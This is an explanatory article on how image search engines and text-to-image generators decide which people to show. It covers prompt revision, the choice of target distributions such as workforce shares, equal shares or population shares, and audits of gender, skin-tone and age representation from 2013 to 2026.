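# From search ranking to generative AI: how fairness interventions moved, and how to audit them

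## How search engines select pictures of people and how generators make them

An image search engine and a text-to-image generator both take a few words and return pictures, very often of people. The search engine finds photographs and drawings that already exist on the web, while the generator is a model that makes new pictures from a written request, called a prompt. The words usually leave a lot unspecified. For example, "CEO" names only a job, but nearly any picture of a CEO shows someone of some apparent sex, age and skin tone, so the system determines what the user left out.

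Researchers began counting who appears in search results in about 2013, and some companies later changed their rankings in response. From 2022, the makers of image generators made similar changes to their own products, whose output has since grown greatly. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) reported over 34 million AI-generated images a day in December 2023. The Next Web reported that by September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counted more than 3 billion a week from its own models, or roughly 430 million a day.

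### From a query to a page of results

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google's guide for website owners describes two preparatory stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download the text, images and video they find, unless the site owner has blocked them or the page requires a login. Then the engine analyses each page, groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group. It stores the results in the index, a very large database, but does not index every page.

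Working out what a picture shows is harder than reading a page, and Google relies heavily on nearby words. It combines computer vision with the caption, the text of the surrounding page and the alt text, a short description that site owners add for people who cannot see the image. The filename also gives a slight clue. So a portrait often becomes a candidate for "CEO" because somebody wrote that word next to it. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson), the first audit of occupations in image search, found that this method can return the wrong pictures: "baker" brought up many people with the surname Baker, and "dishwasher" brought up mostly machines.

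When someone searches for "CEO", the engine looks up pictures whose stored information matches the word. It then scores each picture for relevance. Hundreds of factors can enter that score, including the searcher's location, language and device, which is why a search for bicycle repair shops brings different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Finally, the engine sorts the pictures by score and displays them in that order. Kay and colleagues note from earlier research that people tend to take a high position as a sign of quality.

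A developer can intervene at any of these points. The developer can first widen or narrow what the engine indexes. Outsiders can also change what there is to index, as the photo agency Getty Images and Sheryl Sandberg's Lean In foundation tried to do with stock pictures of working women. Later, the developer can change the scoring formula, or keep the scores and reorder the results afterwards, which is called re-ranking. The last step is filtering, such as with Google's SafeSearch setting, which can blur or block explicit images.

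A developer who changes none of this can still end up with a biased page. Kay and colleagues argue that a search engine with an even-handed algorithm and unprejudiced designers will still pass on any bias in its sources, and that a search company only partly controls those sources.

### From a prompt to a picture

Where a search engine crawls and indexes images, a generator learns during training from a great many images and their captions. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on a combination of publicly available and licensed images and filtered out the most explicit ones, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a public account of the model's risks and safeguards. Because captions in such collections are often vague or wrong, Aditya Ramesh and other OpenAI researchers trained a separate model to write fuller captions and used those instead, which made the generator follow prompts more closely.

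The developer can keep adjusting the model after this first round of training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for one of Google's generators, lists further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which uses feedback from people and automated critics to reward some outputs over others.

When a user asked ChatGPT for a picture of a CEO, the DALL·E 3 system first sent the request to GPT-4, the language model that ran the chat, which could refuse it. Classifiers (programs that sort inputs into allowed and disallowed) and lists of blocked words provided further checks.

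If the request got through, GPT-4 rewrote it. In this step, called prompt revision, a language model automatically rewrites the user's prompt before the picture is made, usually to improve the result. When Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 to generate a banana, the system expanded the prompt into a description of a ripe, unpeeled, glossy fruit on a white background. OpenAI's newer models still revise prompts. OpenAI's documentation from November 2026 gives the example of a request for a cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The request leaves some doubt about which animal has the scarf. The revised version puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly.

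Prompt rewriting can add a minor detail like a scarf, but it can also set the sex and ancestry of a CEO, and it can set them differently each time. The rewriter for Google's Imagen models is on by default. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* includes a sample in which one request for two pictures yields a different description for each.

A text encoder then converts the revised text into long lists of numbers that the image model can use. These numbers reflect how the words relate to one another and, through training, to pictures. "CEO" is therefore associated with whatever regularly accompanied the word in the training data, such as suits and glass offices. If most of the pictures captioned "CEO" showed men, the word is also associated with men.

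There are two main kinds of image generator. A diffusion model starts from random visual noise and removes it in small steps, using the encoded text to guide each step. An autoregressive model builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text and the pieces already in place. Both involve chance, so the same prompt gives a different picture on each run. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 used diffusion, and its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) records the move to an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT. The company did not disclose the design of its 2026 model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

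The last step is a check on the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a monitoring model that examines both the request and the final image and blocks whatever violates policy. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, the main version of the system blocked about 22 per cent of the results, and about 1 per cent were violating images that got through. A filter can also guide generation. If DALL·E 3's classifier flagged a picture as sexually suggestive, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the new picture away from such content.

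A developer who wants different people in the pictures can therefore change the training data, train the model further, alter the revision step, steer the generation or filter the output. Which of these will help depends on where the default comes from. In a small test, Baum and Villasenor prompted DALL·E 3 twenty times for "a successful person" and read the revised prompts. All twenty pictures showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young, but none of the revised prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so those traits came from the image model. Twenty runs of a single prompt cannot give a general rate. Writing other traits into the prompt can override such a default without retraining the model, which helps explain why revision became a favoured place to intervene.

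### Why choosing and making call for different treatment

Every picture in a search result comes from a page with an address. A photograph usually shows an actual person, and a sceptical viewer can often find out whether that person runs a company. A generated picture of a CEO has no source page, and the person in it does not exist. The generator was trained on existing images, but no single one is the source, so observers can record only how the figure looks. Google's Prabhakar Raghavan relied on this difference in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), where he recommended Search over the company's Gemini chatbot for current events and contested topics because Search brings up material from sources across the web.

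Relying on existing pictures also limits what a search company can do. If the index holds three photographs of older women welding, re-ranking cannot add a fourth. A generator can make new pictures, but it can just as easily show people in roles and periods where they never appeared, as Gemini did in early 2024 when it produced inaccurate historical images.

Search engines and image generators also differ in how many pictures they show at once. A page of search results holds dozens, so a single user can see a mix of people. OpenAI's API returns one image unless the developer requests more. Because a single portrait shows only one person, any balance a generator achieves exists across many runs and users, and hardly anyone can see it.

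A generator's pictures can vary from run to run without showing a variety of people. OpenAI tested its 2025 model with prompts such as "a doctor", sampling each 20 times. For prompts about individuals, the results included more than one skin tone for 96 per cent of prompts but more than one gender for only 46 per cent. The figures for DALL·E 3 were 61 and 35 per cent. Search results also vary, by place, language and device, but an auditor can save a definite list of them and count who appears.

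Companies also retire generators. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1, the developer version of that 2025 model, in October 2026, so nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it through that interface. Search engines change constantly too, but the pages and photographs behind an old result may survive.

The distinction between search engines and image generators has recently blurred. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which the system can use live web search and make several images from one prompt. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google's Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) uses images from web search to render specific subjects more accurately. If a generator uses search results to make a picture, a skew in the search ranking could carry over into that picture.

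### Value intervention, diversification and debiasing

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes a lot of argument about image systems.

A value intervention is a deliberate change to a system's output, made because its developer judges the unmodified output socially or ethically undesirable. Some value interventions are unrelated to which people appear in pictures. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI responded to concerns among artists by making its image generator refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

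Diversification means changing a set of results or images so that it covers more kinds of people or things. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI chose to show more varied groups of people when the prompt didn't specify their make-up. The company acknowledged that the results might not reflect the population of any particular culture or region, so matching local demographics was not its goal.

Debiasing means reducing a measured gap between what a system shows and a stated baseline. The closest example in the same system card involves filters on the training data. Filters meant to remove sexual images had also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to generate pictures of women. OpenAI narrowed the filters, partly to reverse that effect. The natural baseline here is the image collection before filtering.

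To illustrate the distinction, suppose women hold 30 per cent of CEO posts and appear in 20 per cent of CEO pictures. Raising their share of the pictures to 30 per cent is debiasing against a workforce baseline. Raising it to 50 per cent overshoots that baseline by 20 points, but could fairly be called debiasing if the stated baseline were equal shares. Adding CEOs of more ages and nationalities without a target figure is only diversification.

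Diversification need not involve a value judgment either. A search engine might return both cats and cars for "jaguar" because the query is ambiguous. Whether a change is a value intervention depends on the developer's reason for it, which outputs alone rarely reveal.

### Timeline, 2013–2026

- July 2013: Kay and colleagues collect Google's top 100 pictures for each of 96 occupations, for a study they publish in 2015.
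- July 2022: OpenAI changes DALL·E 2 to show more varied people when a prompt specifies no race or gender.
- October 2023: OpenAI publishes the DALL·E 3 system card, which describes prompt revision by GPT-4.
- February 2024: Google pauses Gemini's generation of people, and Raghavan explains what went wrong.
- March 2025: OpenAI launches image generation inside GPT-4o and reports the gender, race and skin tone of its output.
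- February 2026: Google releases Nano Banana 2, which draws on images from web search.
- April 2026: OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.0, with live web search in its thinking mode.
- September 2026: OpenAI releases ChatGPT Images 2.5.

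## Choosing what mix of people to aim for

A developer who wants to change who appears in pictures needs a mix of people to aim for, called the target distribution. For "CEO", the target might be that women appear in a third of the pictures, or in half. Auditors need a target too, because they can't say that women appear too rarely without a view on how often women should appear.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. The share of women ranged from 77 to 100 per cent across the models, well above half and even further above women's share of actual chief executives. Whether this is unfair depends on what mix it is compared with, and neither the prompt nor the output specifies one.

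### One page of CEOs, several verdicts

*Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 data) puts women at 33.0 per cent of about 1.8 million chief executives. Someone who types "CEO" may be thinking of much bigger companies than most of these people run. Fortune (2025) counted 52 women leading Fortune 500 companies, or 10.4 per cent. Women make up 49.8 per cent of US residents, according to the United Nations data that Zheng and colleagues use, and about half of the world's population.

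Suppose a search for "CEO" returns 20 pictures, seven of them showing women:

| Target | Women's share | Women in 20 pictures | Verdict on a page with seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US chief executives | 33.0% | 7 | On target |
| Fortune 500 chief executives | 10.4% | 2 | Five too many |
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 | Three too few |
| World population | About 50% | 10 | Three too few |
| US residents | 49.8% | 10 | Three too few |
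| Available pictures, if 20% show women | 20% | 4 | Three too many |
| Every group at least once | None set | 1 or more | Passes |

The disagreement remains even with a more precise measure. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) scores a set of images by adding up the squared gaps between each group's actual and target shares. The page with seven women has an error of 0.0008 if the target is the workforce share and 0.045 if the target is equal shares, more than fifty times as much.

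Zheng and colleagues found the same sensitivity on a large scale. They collected 51,840 texts from six models, covering 12 places and six roles, and compared the characters' ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation with each place's population. Their score runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. When they replaced the population targets with equal shares but kept the same texts, the score for a given combination of place, role and trait changed by about 0.3 on average. Between 13 and 40 per cent of the comparisons changed classification, depending on how large a gap they tolerated.

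### The real occupation

The argument for matching the mix of people shown to workforce shares, which Kay and colleagues call the reality model, is accuracy. People pick up ideas about jobs from pictures, and Kay and colleagues suggested that long exposure to accurate pages might improve viewers' estimates of who does each job. They also expected this approach to reduce perceived quality only slightly, since the results they examined were already fairly close to the official figures.

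The official figure for women's share of chief executives reflects education, promotion, personnel practices and discrimination, among other things. A developer who copies it turns that outcome into a standard for people who don't exist. Zheng and colleagues therefore accept workforce shares only where the declared purpose is to reproduce the workforce, as in a labour-market simulation. They grant that reporting an outcome doesn't endorse its causes. This defence of workforce shares seems right for a search page that someone consults to learn about the job, but it is much weaker for an invented portrait, which reports nothing about anyone.

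A target based on workforce data also needs to be updated as the workforce changes. Women held 27.9 per cent of US chief executive posts in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *39 percent of managers in 2015 were women* (2016), so a target set at that figure would now be about five points too low.

### Equal shares

Equal shares of men and women require no labour statistics and treat neither sex as the default CEO. But researchers who test image generators against this target seldom argue for it. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of that research, found that studies rarely defend their targets. It criticizes treating either a 50/50 split or a match with real-world statistics as a universal ideal that needs no explanation.

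Anyone defending equal shares would have to address their dependence on the list of categories. Women get half of the pictures if the list has two genders, but a third if it also has a nonbinary category. Equal shares for white, Black and Asian CEOs give Asian people a third of the pictures. Splitting "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian raises their combined share to half, although the population hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues add that giving groups equal shares makes individuals unequal, since each member of a small group then carries more weight than each member of a large one.

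*Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection* (Mitchell, Baker and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial answer by restricting the categories to traits tied to differences in social power, such as gender and race. This gives a developer a reason to balance skin tone and ignore eye colour, but the paper doesn't say how finely to divide each trait. That choice matters a great deal for ethnicity but hardly at all for women and men, because those two groups are nearly the same size.

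### The world or one country

A population target gives every person the same weight, so larger groups appear in more of the pictures. The world's population is a natural choice for a product with users everywhere, at least when the request names no place. For women, this target is almost the same as equal shares, so the CEO example makes the choice between them look easier than it is. The two targets differ more for ethnicity. Nearly three-fifths of the world's people live in Asia, whereas Asian people hold 7.0 per cent of US chief executive posts, so a world target would give an American user a page unlike any list of American executives. Users in Lagos or Oslo would also find that the pictures didn't match their own cities. The best reply is that a developer has no obvious reason to prefer any one country when the user hasn't named one, and that a generator's default may lean towards some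 countries anyway.

When the prompt does name a country, Zheng and colleagues defend a target based on its residents. They reason that a picture of "a CEO in the United States" depicts American society, so it matters whether the people who live there can appear in the role. Each resident gets equal weight unless there is a reason to count some more than others, so each group's target is its share of the population. The target doesn't depend on the job, so for women it is 49.8 per cent for CEOs, nurses and welders alike.

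Zheng and colleagues present the premise as open to challenge, and someone who thinks a picture of a CEO should depict the people who hold the job will reject it. They also concede that residents are an imperfect stand-in for citizens or for the intended audience. Their argument doesn't support the further step of using the *user's* country. A user's location is some evidence of who will see the picture but little evidence of whom it should show, since a Canadian may want a picture of a CEO for a talk about Brazil. The user's country is probably best used as a fallback when a request gives no other clue.

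Small groups also rarely appear under any proportional target. If a search engine filled each page with 20 people drawn at random from a population in which a group makes up 1 per cent, about four pages in five would include no one from that group.

### The pictures that already exist

A search engine could instead try to match the mix in the pictures it has indexed. There is no official count of indexed pictures for "CEO", so the 20 per cent in the table is only an illustration. This option appeals because the company makes no judgement about society and passes on what the web contains. Kay and colleagues treat accurate representation of the available material as a real aim that can conflict with social goals.

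But the available pictures reflect the choices of photographers, editors and website owners, who weren't trying to show a representative sample of chief executives. As generated pictures spread, the web will increasingly reflect the defaults of generators too. Nizam and Davis point to research on this loop, in which synthetic images become training data and reinforce existing imbalances. Matching the index still makes sense for a user who wants to know how the web portrays CEOs, such as a media researcher. It is harder to defend for a generator, because the developer has already selected and filtered the training collection and so can't claim to have merely found its mix.

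### Every group at least once

*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest, a platform where people search for and save pictures, diversified fashion and beauty results by skin tone. Pinterest's main measure is more modest. It is the share of queries for which every skin-tone range appears at least once in the top *k* results, where the developer picks *k*. If all the ranges appear for 60 of 100 queries, the score is 0.6. Pictures that show no skin don't count towards *k*.

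This target needs no population statistics. It suits someone looking for clothes or make-up, who may want a few pictures of people with skin like their own more than a mix that matches a census. It also protects small groups, which proportional targets can leave out. Black people hold 5.6 per cent of US chief executive posts. If a search engine filled each page with 20 chief executives picked at random from this group, nearly a third of pages would show no Black CEO.

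A minimum is a very weak standard of fairness, however. A page with 19 men and one woman passes, just as a page with ten women does, even if the one woman is in last place. Zheng and colleagues note that a minimum isn't a full target, because the developer still has to name the groups, set the threshold and decide who fills the remaining places. The natural response is to combine the minimum with another target. Mitchell and colleagues' formula allows for this by giving each group a lower and an upper bound, and Pinterest also tracked how evenly the whole mix was spread relative to a target distribution. For "CEO", a developer might follow workforce shares but require at least one person from each group in every 20 pictures.

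### What the developers said they wanted

In July 2022, OpenAI said that its new technique for DALL·E 2 would make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Read literally, this makes the world's population the target, but it doesn't say how closely the pictures should match it. OpenAI's reported evaluation didn't test for a match either. Users were 12 times more likely with the technique to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but a set with equal numbers from five ethnic groups could do well on that question while being far from the world's mix.

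Google's stated aim in 2024 was looser still. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks Gemini for football players may want "a range of people", because its users come from all over the world. That rules out a set in which everyone has the same ethnicity but allows nearly any other mix. He wanted accuracy instead when the user asks for a particular kind of person or a historical setting.

Of the three companies, only Pinterest published an aim that someone could check with a calculation. Pinterest also had an easier job, because results for summer dresses don't imply anything about who wears them, while a page of CEOs can look like a statement about who runs companies.

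Nizam and Davis's system lets users choose equal shares, national or global figures, or their own mix. A language model looks up the statistics and provides sources and a confidence level, and the system then writes prompts for each group in the chosen proportions. This makes the target visible and open to dispute, but not necessarily fair, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge, because a user can choose a biased one. Defaults would still matter, since many users will never change the setting. When the system finds no reliable figures, it uses equal shares across six skin types unless the user specifies otherwise.

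The generated images may not match even a well-chosen target. Labour statistics use categories such as "Black or African American", while Nizam and Davis measure skin tone, because nobody can reliably tell race from a generated face. Race and skin tone don't correspond one to one, so their system can follow the workforce figures exactly in its prompts without guaranteeing any particular mix of skin tones in the images.

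### Describing the world or widening what seems possible

Many of these disputes come from a disagreement about what the pictures are for. One view is that they should show viewers what the world is like, and the other is that they should widen viewers' sense of who could do a job, even if that means showing a larger share of women than the job currently has. Kay and colleagues set out both options and declined to choose between them.

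One experiment measured how much a page of pictures can change what people believe. Participants estimated the share of women in various occupations, and two weeks later they saw a page of up to eight pictures with an altered gender mix and estimated again. On average, the page accounted for about 7 per cent of the second estimate. At that rate, raising a CEO page from 33 to 50 per cent women would move a viewer's estimate by little more than one percentage point. So a single balanced page does little to mislead people or change their minds. Larger effects may build up over years, as research on television suggests, but this experiment tested only one exposure.

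The experiment also measured beliefs about how common women are in a job, which is different from believing that a woman could do it. A girl can look at a page of CEOs and conclude that women run companies without concluding that women run half of them. If the aim is to show that women can do a job, matching the existing workforce share is largely enough, because when that share is 33 per cent, a random page of 20 people will almost always include several women. This aim therefore gives a developer little reason to go from 33 to 50 per cent. It is a much stronger reason to increase the share of groups that a proportional page would often omit.

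Widening the mix also has a drawback. Kay and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to pages that matched an occupation's gender stereotype, so users may find a balanced page worse, at least at first. Search researchers traditionally valued diversity because it helped searchers by covering the different things a query might mean. Silva and colleagues distinguish that from fair representation, which concerns the people and items shown. Serving searchers and representing people fairly can conflict when users prefer the stereotype.

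For some requests, the descriptive view has no statistics to draw on. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts chief executives, but nobody counts happy people by ethnicity, and Nizam and Davis instruct their language model to return no figures for "a happy person". Engelmann and Susser (2026) make a broader objection in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, arguing that many social groups, perhaps most, lack the stable boundaries needed to judge whether a depiction is accurate. They would replace accuracy with the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of participatory parity, which is met when people can take part in social life as equals.

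Participatory parity reveals failures that counting misses. Mitchell and colleagues show a set of pictures for "construction worker" that includes several genders. The men appear on realistic modern building sites, while the women and others appear as historical nostalgia, toys, clip art or bystanders. Such a set could meet any of the numerical targets above and still suggest that women don't belong on a building site. But participatory parity gives developers no number to aim for, so it works better as a check on a numerical target than as a replacement for one.

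*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* proposes a useful distinction between bias and fairness. "Bias" would mean a measured difference, such as 20 per cent of pictures against 33 per cent of posts. "Fairness" would require a defended ideal and a rule for deciding when a gap is too large. An accurate labour statistic can therefore settle whether a model is biased, but not whether it is fair.

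### When the user gets one picture

A page of results can be 33 per cent women, but a generator's single portrait of a CEO can't.

Some targets don't work for a single picture of one person. Pinterest's measure is always zero when *k* is smaller than the number of groups, so it is zero for one such picture, which can't include every skin-tone range. In Mitchell and colleagues' worked example, their diversity score is also zero for each portrait on its own, whoever is in it.

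Quotas fail in a more damaging way when each batch has only one image. Nizam and Davis set the number of images for each group by multiplying its target share by the batch size and rounding to the nearest whole number. With 100 images, a 33 per cent target for women produces 33 women. With one image, the women's 0.33 rounds to zero and the men's 0.67 rounds to one, so every user would get a man even though the system had followed its rule exactly.

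A developer can avoid this by drawing at random, so that each request has a 33 per cent chance of producing a woman. Zheng and colleagues understand targets this way, as applying to the pattern over many repetitions, so that no single invented character is an error. Such a target makes sense as a policy for the developer and as something for an auditor to test, but it does less for the user. At 33 per cent, someone who asks for three CEOs still has a 30 per cent chance of seeing three men. At 50 per cent, the chance is about 12 per cent.

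The pattern also has to hold for each kind of request separately. If users requested CEOs and nurses equally often, a generator that drew every CEO as a man and every nurse as a woman would still produce equal shares of men and women overall.

Mitchell and colleagues also define inclusion, which can be applied to a single picture and measures how well it represents a particular user. Their example is a 70-year-old woman with very dark skin who searches for "scientist". All three candidate pictures show women, so the set has no gender diversity, but one is closer to her in skin tone than the others and scores highest overall. To choose that picture, the system would have to know or guess her age, sex and skin tone, and the choice would not help if she wanted a picture of somebody else. Returning four varied portraits and letting her choose requires none of that information, and restores some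 of the choice she would have with a page of search results.

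## Counting who appears in results and in generated images

To check a system against a target, an auditor chooses queries or prompts, collects the resulting images, labels the people in them by apparent gender, skin tone or age, and compares the counts with a baseline such as workforce shares. Researchers developed this procedure for search engines and later applied it to image generators.

### Forty-five occupations in July 2013

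Kay and colleagues started from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations. They left out jobs with no single obvious search term, such as "musicians, singers, and related workers", and jobs whose usual names indicate the worker's sex, such as "seamstress". That left 96 terms. Between 26 and 29 July 2013, they downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to record whether each picture showed women, men, children or people of unknown gender. Three workers labelled each picture, and the researchers used the majority label.

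The researchers then dropped more than half of the terms because they could not count the pictures reliably. For "firefighter", only 64 per cent of the pictures got a majority label, since many showed dark silhouettes in uniform. Pictures of hairdressers usually included a client, so the label "woman" could belong to either person. The researchers decided against asking the workers which person had the job, because a worker might answer from a stereotype, and the count would then partly measure the workers' expectations. The mix of men and women in the remaining 45 occupations did not differ detectably from that in the Bureau's full list of 535.

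For an occupation in which half the workers are women, Kay and colleagues estimated that about 45 per cent of the pictures would show women. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 38.9 to 48.2 per cent. The shortfall was therefore probably real but small. It was much larger for some jobs. *Who's a CEO?* (Langston, 2015), written for the University of Washington, reported that women made up 11 per cent of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27 per cent of US chief executives.

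Kay and colleagues also tested whether the pages exaggerated stereotypes, so that a job with 75 per cent men would have more than 75 per cent men in its pictures. A curve that allowed for such exaggeration fitted better than one that didn't, but the test gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for exaggeration is therefore weaker than the evidence that the pages show too few women overall. If both effects are real, they combine to lower the share of women shown in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones.

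The same paper looked at how the pictures portrayed people. Workers rated the top eight pictures of women and the top eight of men for each occupation on adjectives such as "professional" and "provocative". They rated people of a job's majority sex as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. Kay and colleagues called this the "sexy construction worker problem", after the many pictures of women in hard hats who were almost certainly models in costume. They couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the pictures and how much from the raters. In a further test, participants who picked one of eight pictures to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation tended to choose someone of the job's majority sex, even when the analysis controlled for how professional the pictures looked.

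Kay and colleagues did not separate the effect of Google's ranking from the effect of what was on the web, so these findings do not establish a cause.

### Later counts of search results

Three later audits compared Google's pictures with the US workforce. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, used a computer program to label more than 10,000 pictures. It began with 239 job titles but kept only 105, because searches for the others didn't return mainly pictures of the worker ("physical therapist" showed patients). *An Image of Society* (Metaxa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with newer workforce data and added race. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) used Google's top 100 pictures, collected in August 2020, for each of 3,495 English words for kinds of people, from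 "doctor" to "friend". It could match 685 of these words to official job statistics.

| Audit | Occupations compared | Workforce data from | Women in pictures | Women in the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 45 | 2012 | 45% | 50% |
| Lam and colleagues | 105 | 2017 | 40% | 46% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | Common occupations | 2020 | 42% | 50% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | 685 | 2019 | About 42% | 46% |

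The first and third rows are estimates for a job with equal numbers of women and men, and the other two are averages over all the jobs compared. The figure in the last row is converted from a score that runs from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men).

The gaps are all between about 3 and 8 points, which is fairly consistent given that the four teams used different jobs and labelling methods. Metaxa and colleagues saw little improvement since the 2013 collection. Their 42 per cent lies inside Kay and colleagues' confidence interval, so there is no good evidence of a decline either. The gap for race was proportionally larger. People of colour appeared in 16 per cent of pictures for an occupation where they make up 22 per cent of workers, a shortfall of more than a quarter, compared with about a sixth for women.

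The average gap is modest, but gaps for individual jobs vary widely. Lam and colleagues found that images showed too few women for 57 per cent of the jobs they studied and too many for 42 per cent. Women's share of the people pictured was within five percentage points of their share of workers for only 16 per cent of jobs. The ten largest shortfalls averaged 33 points. Women made up 10 per cent of the people pictured for "chief executive" and 28 per cent of those employed. That job is therefore an extreme case, and generalizing from it would overestimate the problem.

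The Pew team also recorded position, which affects a group's exposure, meaning its share of viewers' attention. On average, the first woman appeared at position 3.7 and the first man at position 2.0. Some of that difference would arise even without bias in the ordering. If 40 per cent of the pictures show women and the order is random, the first woman will appear at about position 2.5 on average and the first man at about 1.7. Jobs with very few women will widen the difference. A fairer test would compare the order with a shuffled version of the same page.

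Guilbeault and colleagues' main claim is that pictures are more gendered than text. They measured how closely each word was associated with women or men in Google News articles, using a model that places words near each other when they occur in similar contexts. On their scale from −1 to 1, the average leaned towards men by 0.03 in the text and by 0.14 in the pictures. They explain that a sentence about a doctor can leave out the doctor's gender, while a photograph can't. The exact ratio between the two averages is uncertain, because a score of 1 means "all men" for pictures but only "the most male word in the set" for text. The researchers report that other ways of aligning the scales gave the same result.

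All of these audits used queries that researchers had chosen. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) instead examined real searches, using 54,070 different image queries from 643 US residents who had installed a browser extension. Most queries either had nothing to do with people or named a particular person, such as Taylor Swift. Removing these, along with queries that already specified who should appear, such as "fall outfits women", left 1,481, about 3 per cent. More than 30 per cent of the remaining queries concerned fashion. So the occupation searches that dominate the research are a small part of what people search for, and a search company could confine any intervention to a small share of its traffic.

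The researchers ran the queries on Google and Bing in August 2022 and labelled the faces in the top 15 results for 220 of the queries. They weighted each picture by how often people click at its position, so their figures reflect exposure, not just presence. Women and men appeared about equally often. The most common skin tone was the second lightest on a ten-tone scale, and roughly two-thirds of the pictures showed people with one of the three lightest tones. More than four-fifths showed people who looked 40 or younger, although the country's median age is about 39.

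Age also interacts with gender. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women looked younger than men in every source. For celebrities with known birth dates, the average gap was 6.5 years on IMDb and 3.3 on Wikipedia, so errors in judging age from faces can't explain all of it. US statistics show no systematic age difference between working women and men. The gap was wider in better-paid and more prestigious occupations, although these correlations were weak (around 0.1, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A page of CEO images could have the right number of women but show them at the start of their careers beside experienced men, which a count of gender alone would miss.

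### What a label records

Every figure above depends on a person or program assigning a face to a category. People label gender fairly consistently. In Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 study, all three labellers agreed on the gender in 91 per cent of pictures. Gleason and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when labellers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.85 for gender and nearly as high for age, but only 0.44 to 0.52 for skin tone.

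The disagreement about skin tone is also partly systematic. Gleason and colleagues found that labellers' self-reported skin tone correlated with the tones they chose for others (0.21). The choice of labellers can therefore shift the result, and the labellers in that study were mostly light-skinned. Recruiting a varied group and publishing its make-up would at least let readers judge the risk.

Even when labellers agree, their labels record perceived gender, which may differ from how the person identifies. Most audits also use only two gender categories. Kay and colleagues did so because the official job statistics do. Labellers in the 2024 Guilbeault study could choose "non-binary", but did so in only 2 per cent of judgements. The researchers excluded those judgements and collected new labels. Such counts can't show whether nonbinary people appear, and a low number of "non-binary" labels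 may mean only that nobody can see that identity in a face.

Researchers can sometimes check the labels they give real people against recorded facts. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their 2024 analysis on more than 500,000 pictures of celebrities whose gender was on record and got similar results. Generated people have no such records, so *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) argues against assigning them a gender or ethnicity and compares the pictures by visual similarity instead.

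Skin tone is visible, so it seems to avoid this problem, but auditors still need a scale. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types based on how skin responds to sun. Its developers worked mainly with white populations, and it distinguishes poorly among darker tones. In 2022, Google introduced the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten tones and covers darker skin better. With either scale, auditors record only how light or dark skin is, so people with noticeably different hues can get the same score. There is also no census of Monk tones. Gleason and colleagues compared their results with the scale's midpoint, 5.5, which shows that the pictures skew toward lighter skin but not how far they differ from the US population.

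Lighting also affects skin-tone measurements. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background moved a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Generators make this worse because they often produce warm, cinematic light. Balestri's program therefore estimates the colour of the light from the brightest part of the background and corrects for it. It then masks the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, groups the remaining skin pixels by colour, and matches the dominant colours to the nearest tone on the scale. The program can't correct for make-up. The generated women often wore blush, which made their measured skin darker and may explain part of the difference Balestri found between women and men.

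Using a program to choose the labels saves money but introduces errors. *Gender Shades*, an earlier audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that Balestri recounts, found that commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on more than 30 per cent of darker-skinned women. If an audit uses such a program to choose its labels, the mistakes fall mostly on the group the audit is supposed to protect.

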